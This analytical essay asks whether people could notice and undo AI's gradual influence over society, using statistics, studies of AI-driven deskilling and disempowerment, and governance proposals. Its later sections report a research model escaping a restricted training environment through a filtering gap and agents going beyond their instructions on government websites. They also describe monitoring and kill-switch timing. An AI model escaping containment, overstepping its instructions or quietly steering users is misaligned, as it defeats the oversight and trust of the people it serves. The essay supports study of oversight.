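Suppose an AI assistant made people one percentage point more likely to pick the first of two options they like equally. In 1,000 such choices, a person would pick it about 510 times instead of 500. But the count also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 16 (half the square root of the number of choices, if they are independent and 50–50). More than a quarter of people with no assistant would pick the first option at least 510 times, so one person could not detect the influence even by keeping a careful count.

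| Number of choices | Extra choices of the first option | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 16 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 20 |

The influence becomes visible in larger samples because it grows in proportion to the number of choices, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. At three choices a day, one person would need about nine years to make 10,000, and their tastes would probably change by then. A company with a million users could collect a million choices in a day.

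Nobody knows whether people would choose exactly 50–50 without the assistant, so the company also needs a comparison group of similar people who don't have it. With a million choices from each group, the standard deviation of the difference between the two counts is about 707, and a gap of 10,000 is still 14 times that. The company should assign people to the groups at random, because those who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

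This is a counterexample to the argument's second step, because the company could discover where the assistant was leading people without knowing anything about its inner workings. But the discovery would show only that the assistant influenced people. To learn whether it was steering them toward the first option, the company would have to cancel the effect and see whether it came back by another route.

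It would also have to choose the right outcome to count. Testing a thousand outcomes at the usual 5% significance level would produce about fifty false alarms, but a gap of 14 standard deviations would still stand out among them.

A small influence is harder to find when many separate systems produce it. Suppose a hundred companies each have 10,000 choices from users and 10,000 from a comparison group. Each company sees a gap of about 100 between the groups, with a standard deviation of 71. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, so most companies would ignore it. Someone could be almost certain of the influence only by combining all the companies' figures, which cover the same two million choices as before.

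### When no comparison group is left

People who don't use an AI assistant still read what its users write and buy what shops stock for those users. If the assistant moves its users by one point and indirectly moves everyone else by 0.8 points, a study comparing the two groups would measure a gap of only 0.2 points. A large enough study would detect that gap, but would put the influence on users at a fifth of its true size. If everyone else also moved by a full point, there would be no gap to detect, even though the whole society had shifted.

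Once everyone uses the assistant, researchers can compare the present only with the past. Societies change for many reasons at once, so if opinion on some question normally drifts by two points a year, nobody could identify a one-point shift caused by AI. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the drift is a real change in opinion and doesn't average out.

Researchers can still study AI's effect on science by comparing papers that used AI with papers that did not. Hao and colleagues could show that papers using AI covered a narrower range of topics because more than 99% of the papers they studied had not used it. If nearly every paper used AI, there would be almost no papers without it to compare against.

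Governments and companies could deliberately preserve comparison groups by introducing a system in different regions at different dates, or by switching it off for randomly chosen users for a few months. People without the system would lose its benefits, and a few months might not undo what users had already learned from it. Comparing two AI systems is easier, but it reveals only how their effects differ, so it would miss any influence that both have on people to the same degree.

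Even a good comparison group doesn't help if AI distorts the measurements. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, describe police systems that appear to make a community safer but actually reduce complaints and hide information about failures. They think people might not quite realise they were losing control until society depended almost entirely on AI. In Wiener's condition, false figures make U longer, and growing dependence makes A longer because a system that runs almost everything takes more time to replace.

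### Who holds the figures

The pooled data usually belong to the companies whose systems might be exerting the influence. Researchers have argued for years about whether social media algorithms make politics more polarised. Whittlestone and Clarke say this is because only the companies have the data for a thorough analysis, and those companies have little incentive to do one or publish it.

Chatbots raise the same problem. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that data on how people use AI are "concentrated in a handful of labs" when it described a trial of outside access. Research groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, security, confidentiality and accuracy, but could not suppress inconvenient findings.

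The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks (those that affect other people or are hard to undo). In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction and Claude assisted. These figures are somewhat reassuring about who was in charge of each conversation, but they can't be used to tell whether Claude's help moved users as a whole slightly in one direction, because the data include no non-users for comparison.

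The outside researchers also depended on Claude to read the conversations. To protect users' privacy, they saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could lead to misleading categories, and that such errors were hard to catch because nobody could check the original conversations.

### What Claude's users noticed

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that AI was distorting people's judgement. The paper considers people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about a situation are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest, an AI might convince them that the forest is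 scrubland, press them to put jobs above nature, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for such distortion. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. According to Anthropic's summary, severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software.

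More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Approval was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and for those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of the AI. Approval was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or accepted judgements that were not their own.

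The contrast suggests that people notice a regrettable action more readily than a false belief, but it arises partly from the method. The signs of a distorted action often included expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected. And people who have come to believe something false have reason to like the conversation that persuaded them. The ratings do indicate that user satisfaction is a poor way to detect distorted beliefs.

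Users in these conversations usually asked for the guidance they received, with questions such as "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?". Anthropic describes them as giving up their judgement voluntarily. Someone who asks for a verdict and gets one has little reason to suspect any influence.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell why. Claude, its users, or the kind of user who leaves ratings might have changed, and comparing the present only with the past cannot show which.

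Experiments can separate these causes. *Who's in Charge?* cites a 2023 study in which Jakesch and colleagues found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions people expressed. It also cites a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattering AI made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. Both studies show influence, but not that it went unnoticed. To test that, researchers would have to ask participants whether the AI had affected them and compare their answers with the actual effect.

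Sharma and colleagues looked for the few conversations with large distortions, but tiny distortions in nearly every conversation could also change a society's direction. At the rate they found, about 760 in a million conversations would have severe potential for distorted beliefs, and these might push people in many different directions. An influence that shifted choices by one percentage point in the same direction would change 10,000 in a million, even though each conversation might deserve a rating of "none" for distortion.

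### Other minds that people cannot read

People already live under the authority of other people whose thinking they can't inspect. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold AI to a standard no human meets. A judge's stated reasons for a sentence don't reveal the mental process behind it, and people often invent explanations afterwards without realising it. Research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors. Young (2022) reports a similar view from the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand explanations from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions.

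Zerilli and colleagues want AI to give the kind of reasons people give one another. For example, a driver might learn from an insurer's system that they would have qualified for the lowest price if no more than 10% of their driving had been at night. For high-stakes decisions, they also want regular independent checks of how well the decision-maker performs, whether a person or a machine.

The comparison with people is fair for a single decision, but bias across many decisions is easier to notice when different people make them. Suppose a bank has a hundred loan officers who each decide 1,000 similar applications, and most approve about 500. An officer with a hidden prejudice who approves only 400 would be easy to spot, at more than six standard deviations below the others, even though the officers' minds are no easier to read than an AI model. If one model with the same prejudice replaced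 all hundred officers, it would approve about 400 of every 1,000 applications at every branch, and no branch would stand out.

Zerilli and colleagues consider a related objection, that one algorithm can rule over millions of people. They reply that a supreme court does too, and that wide effects justify strict standards for any decision-maker. This answers the objection about scale but doesn't replace the lost comparison. A country with one supreme court can at least compare itself with other countries. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

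Reasons for individual decisions can also be accurate and still leave out the overall direction. A driver can learn from the insurer's explanation how to get a lower price, but not that the same prices, offered to millions of drivers, are making it harder for hospitals to staff their night shifts.

### Control from the outside

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list many ways to control AI that require little or no knowledge of its inner workings. Auditors can test a system before and during its use. Circuit breakers can stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Designers can follow the principle of least privilege, which gives the system access only to what its task requires. They can also make its actions reversible.

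A bank could apply all of these to an AI agent that pays its bills. It might limit each payment to $10,000, delay payments for a day so that staff can cancel them, and halt the agent if it spends twice the usual amount. The delay makes H longer and the automatic halt makes A shorter, so the bank can satisfy Wiener's condition without examining the AI's weights.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that letting AI complete larger tasks from end to end would make its work harder to follow and control. But they expect market forces to discourage this, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They also expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, which would rule out a robot that stole paperclips because someone wanted them quickly.

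These safeguards work best against failures that someone can see and define in advance. A system that exerts a steady one-point influence crosses no threshold and may have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast transport, where people can usually trace a crash to a faulty product, with social media, where harm is extremely hard to attribute and regulators have been slow to act. Loss of control over a society's direction would probably resemble the harms of social media more than a crash.

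They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, AI wouldn't need unusual powers of persuasion to have a small influence on evenly balanced choices, because the person loses nothing by choosing either option.

People might also fail to notice that a system was directing events even if everyone could read it. Suppose a city sends repair crews wherever residents complain most, using a published one-page formula. Wealthier residents complain more, so their streets improve, and more wealthy people move there and complain in turn. After twenty years, the formula has helped divide the city by income. Nobody checked for this effect, although anyone could have predicted it from the formula and a map of complaints.

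### What opacity adds

Opacity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to direct events unnoticed. It mainly makes people wait for results before they can detect a problem. Suppose schools adopt an AI tutor that makes pupils dependent on it, and the change becomes irreversible after ten years, when the last teachers who can manage without it retire. Replacing the tutor would take four years, so people would have to start by year six. If the harm shows up in national results only after eight years, they are two years too late. If developers could find the cause inside the model after one year, there would be five years to spare. A trial with a comparison group might also reveal the harm in time, after three years, so good measurement can make up for much of the model's opacity.

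Checking an AI system's results can't fully make up for being unable to read its model. Results show how a system has behaved so far, and one that behaves well in familiar conditions might behave differently in new ones. Reading the model might reveal this in advance. It would have helped less with Lem's regulator, because the missing fact was about human genes, not the machine.

Opacity matters most when everyone uses the same few AI systems, leaving no comparison group. Statistics could then show that society was changing, but not how much of the change came from AI. To find out, people would have to examine how the systems work internally or keep part of the population free of AI influence.

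## Whether people could resist or reverse it

People who noticed that AI was directing events would still have to change course. They would need the skill to do the work themselves, a substitute for the AI, the authority to order the change, and enough time to complete it.

### Whether people could still do the work

Some of the best evidence on whether AI erodes skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced it to point out suspicious spots on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. If AI caused the whole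 drop, the doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients for every thousand they examined without it.

AI may not have caused the whole drop. Nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so a change in the kind of patient could explain part of it. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

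A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before and 30.0% after. Six did worse afterwards, five did better and two stayed about the same. Some did only a few examinations in the last phase, and the less experienced doctors may have been improving with practice, which could hide a loss of skill.

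Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. A temporary loss of skill would be dangerous if the AI failed suddenly, but it would be much less of an obstacle to a planned withdrawal over a year or two.

Randomised trials give clearer evidence of cause and effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 1,222 participants in all. In one, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could use a chatbot that already had the answers. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

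| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the top row is probably too large. Liu and colleagues dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. When they instead tested everyone before the chatbot appeared, the gap shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

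In that improved trial, people who said they had mainly asked AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. This suggests that how people use AI matters a great deal, but participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task from the start.

Liu and colleagues think the effect could reinforce itself, because quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, which makes the next request for help more tempting. But their trials lasted about 15 minutes and they tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect builds up over years of use or wears off by the next morning. Some of the skipping may just have come from irritation at losing a useful tool.

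Even a lasting effect on the average person's skills would be weak evidence of whether a society could manage without AI. A country needs everyone to be able to read, but it needs only a few thousand people who can run the electricity grid by hand. Whether it can run the grid without AI depends on whether those few stay in practice and are replaced when they retire, not on how skilled the average person is.

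The fewer experts remain, the longer a society would also take to train enough new ones. Suppose a country needs 10,000 people with some skill, and each expert can train two others every four years, tripling the number of experts. The country would have enough after four years if it started with 5,000 experts, but would need twenty years if it started with 100. A society that waits until nearly all its experts have gone therefore has a much harder job than one that acts when half are left.

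### Whether there is anything to switch to

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, partly reversed its move to AI. In early 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human, though it kept the assistant.

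Klarna could reverse course because conditions were highly favourable. Customers complained about bad service, so the company learned of the problem within months. Plenty of people could do the job after a little training. One executive could order the change, and the company could make it gradually while the AI kept answering easy questions. Klarna regained control over one part of its business. An air traffic authority that had let its controllers go would find it much harder to rebuild its staff, because controllers take years to train.

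Switching to another AI system can be easier than going back to people, but this depends on the number of suppliers. By one estimate mentioned earlier, three companies supplied 88% of business access to large language models in late 2025. Suppose three suppliers can each serve 100 million users and currently serve 80 million each. If one shuts down, the other two can serve only 200 million of the 240 million users, leaving one in six without service. Actual spare capacity may be smaller. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT tier because it was short of computing power. A government might therefore hesitate to shut down a major supplier even after finding something wrong with its model.

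Models that anyone can download reduce this dependence. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep using it if the supplier closes or changes its terms. But if the model's makers discover a serious fault, they can't recall it. They can publish a corrected version, but they can't delete the copies on other people's machines, and a single surviving copy is enough to make more. The largest models need a lot of specialised hardware, so a government could still restrict them by regulating the data centres that run them, but smaller models would be almost impossible to withdraw.

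Opacity also makes replacement risky, because people who don't know everything a system does can't list everything its successor must do. A hospital's scheduling system might learn to keep beds free when a flu outbreak begins in a neighbouring region, without anyone asking it to or knowing that it does. The managers could run a new system alongside the old one for six months and compare their decisions, which would reveal most of the everyday differences. But if such outbreaks happen once every five years on average, the trial would have only about a 10% chance of including one. Without one, the hospital probably wouldn't discover the loss until the next outbreak.

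### Who can order a stop

Chin and colleagues point out that whether there is control depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level. A company might regain control of a runaway agent while the public has no control over the company. A government might control every company in its territory but be unable to slow development worldwide. OpenAI's experience in 2026 is an example of the first case.

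*OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reported that on 20 September an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses, and the existing kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. The pause was OpenAI's second in three months, and it expected to need more.

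OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that frontier training no longer has live internet access and that the company's strongest models now continually test the barriers around it. It also describes a new central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that this system covers every job in which research models produce output and is designed to stop those jobs if the system itself breaks down.

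The switch takes 35 seconds, but that is only the last part of the delay. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes rules from August under which automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff must then pause the job unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A halt could therefore come an hour and 35 seconds after detection. Halving the time for a decision would save 15 minutes, while a faster switch could save at most 35 seconds. The switch also doesn't help with behaviour that the monitors miss, just as Lem's safety brake didn't help with a medicine that seemed harmless.

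The pause and the switch gave OpenAI more control over its own research systems, but nobody outside the company gained the power to stop those systems, and rival laboratories did not have to wait. Siddiqui reported that Sam Altman had discussed a voluntary pause that other laboratories would join, but that agreement might be hard to reach. Any laboratory that kept going would gain ground on the ones that stopped.

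In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools might give governments some control over the course of development, but the signatories could only ask for them. The signatories also had some power of their own because the laboratories needed their work. They would have less once AI could do most AI research, which is a good reason to use it early. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that the leading companies had settled on the mild word "pacing" and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

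In November, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law for the leading American laboratories. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and it would let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

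The wait would give people more time to meet the condition we took from Wiener's warning, that they understand a problem and act on it before the harm is irreversible. Suppose a laboratory needs six months to build each much stronger model. A 90-day wait would lengthen that to nine months, so four generations would take three years instead of two. Evaluators would have three months with each new model before it influenced its successor, which might be enough to find a tendency to cheat on tests but would be too short to find out whether a model was slowly changing what the public believed. Laboratories might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, unless the law defined "much stronger" by the total change since the last review.

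Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford assessments and outside testers more easily than a small one, and a small rival might never catch up. But the wait would also delay Anthropic's own models, and a rule that benefits its author can still be good. A more worrying kind of capture would come later if officials depended on the laboratories for the expertise to judge them, because the government would then have the power to block training but be unable to tell when to use it.

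Another objection to the proposal is that other countries might not wait. According to Condon, Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. If the lead were six months, two 90-day waits would use it up unless Chinese laboratories waited too. An American law could therefore gain some time but could not control development worldwide for long. Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that same week to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, so an international arrangement was at least conceivable. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for laboratories to act together and for governments to help monitor and coordinate them.

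### The case for not building it

In a March 2025 essay, Aguirre says he thinks people should avoid the problem by not building the systems that would take control. He opposes building AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the best humans. People would still build "Tool AI", which could be extremely capable but would not combine all three at that level. A program that designs drugs better than any chemist would be acceptable if it could not also run a company and decide for itself what to do next.

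Under his plan, governments would require companies to account for the computation they use and would cap it, both for training a model and for running one. The cap on running models is meant to limit their speed as well as their power. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so governments could enforce the caps through the supply chain and through security features in the chips. Developers of systems with the dangerous combination would also face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. Weaker systems would be exempt from strict liability, and safety requirements would rise with risk.

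Aguirre also answers the objection that somebody will build these systems anyway. Companies and governments race because each expects the winner to gain power, but he argues that AGI, his term for the combined system, "will absorb and seek power rather than grant it". If they believed this, they would have no reason to race. He compares his proposed limits to those already placed on nuclear technology and human bioengineering, and he allows that humanity as a whole could later deliberately decide to build something more powerful.

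Of all these measures, Aguirre's would give people the most control over development if enough countries enforced it, but enforcement would get harder over time. If researchers halved the computation needed for a given performance every year, a cap that was safe at first would, after five years, permit models that would originally have needed 32 times as much computation. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, despite objections from people who relied on models just below it.

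A ban on such systems would also do little to prevent gradual disempowerment. Banks could still delegate lending to one tool and hiring to another, and none of the tools would need to be autonomous, general and highly intelligent at once. Aguirre expects tools to be disruptive too, but considers their risks governable. That seems right for any one tool, but with thousands of them together, people would also need limits on what they delegate, which a cap on computing power doesn't provide.

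### When reversal is possible but nobody does it

Lock-in is a state of affairs that people can no longer change in practice. It can happen even if no AI resists, because the losses from reversal may be too great for anyone in power to choose it.

Let C be the one-off cost of taking back control, b the yearly benefit of having it back, and T the number of years that decision-makers care about. They will act only if

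bT > C

Suppose reversal would cost 10% of a year's national income, and people value regaining control at 1% of income a year. Over twenty years, the benefit is twice the cost. But a government that thinks only about its four-year term counts a benefit of 4% against a cost of 10%, so it leaves reversal to its successors. If they reason the same way, no government will reverse course, even though all of them might agree that the country should do so one day.

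The cost of reversal would probably rise in the meantime, as experts retired and more institutions adapted to the AI. At 25% of a year's income, reversal would no longer be worthwhile even over twenty years. The benefit might also seem smaller to people who had grown up with AI in charge and saw nothing wrong with it. The backlash Jedlička describes could still lead to reversal, because angry voters may value control at far more than 1% of their income, but it would have to come while the cost was still bearable.

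This is a reason to keep reversal easy from the start. Training some people to work without AI, keeping a second supplier and writing expiry dates into mandates are, like insurance, expenses with no visible return in a normal year. They are also the first things a company under competitive pressure would cut, so governments would probably have to require them.

### Making a case against a system nobody understands

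Opacity also makes it harder to challenge an AI system in court or in politics, because challengers usually have to show that it caused harm. One example is the assistant that made people choose the first of two options 510 times in a thousand instead of 500. A person who regrets one of those 510 choices can't show that the assistant caused it, since 500 of them would have happened anyway. The chance that it made the difference is about 2%, and civil courts normally require more than 50%, so every individual claim would fail even though the assistant did influence people's choices.

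Strict liability would not help here. It spares claimants from proving that the developer was careless, which is difficult when nobody understands the model, but they must still prove that the model caused their loss. A regulator acting for everyone at once could do better, because the effect would be obvious across a million choices. The regulator would need the company's data and the legal power to act on a statistical result.

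Another remedy is to put the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, supports requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those engineers make for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability, which makes the same rigour hard to achieve.

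The burden of proof could matter more than how well anyone understands the system. An opaque system can keep running if critics must first show that it is dangerous, but must stay off if the developer must first show that it is safe. A strict requirement to show safety might stop frontier development altogether, since nobody can yet make such a case to the standard of a nuclear plant. A lenient one might accept whatever the developer could produce. In either case, the public would gain control only if somebody outside the company judged the developer's argument.

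People have nevertheless stopped technologies that they did not understand. The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz connected it with severe birth defects, and its maker withdrew it there the same month. Nobody knew then how the drug caused the defects. Takumi Ito and colleagues did not identify a protein that it binds to in the body until 2010, 49 years after the withdrawal.

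The thalidomide example shows that people can stop using a harmful technology without understanding how it works, so AI's opacity alone need not prevent them from stopping it. Stopping thalidomide was possible because the defects were rare and unmistakable, they could be traced to one product, and doctors could prescribe other sedatives the next day. Even so, the drug harmed around 10,000 children first. An AI system that slightly changed everyone's choices would leave no such pattern, and institutions might depend on it in a way that nobody depended on thalidomide.

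Thalidomide's withdrawal was not final either. Doctors later found that the drug helps treat some cancers and a complication of leprosy, and they now prescribe it under strict controls. People who halt an AI system by mistake can usually restart it, although they may lose a great deal in the meantime, such as earlier access to new treatments. If they let a system run until they can no longer manage without it, they may be unable to undo the mistake.
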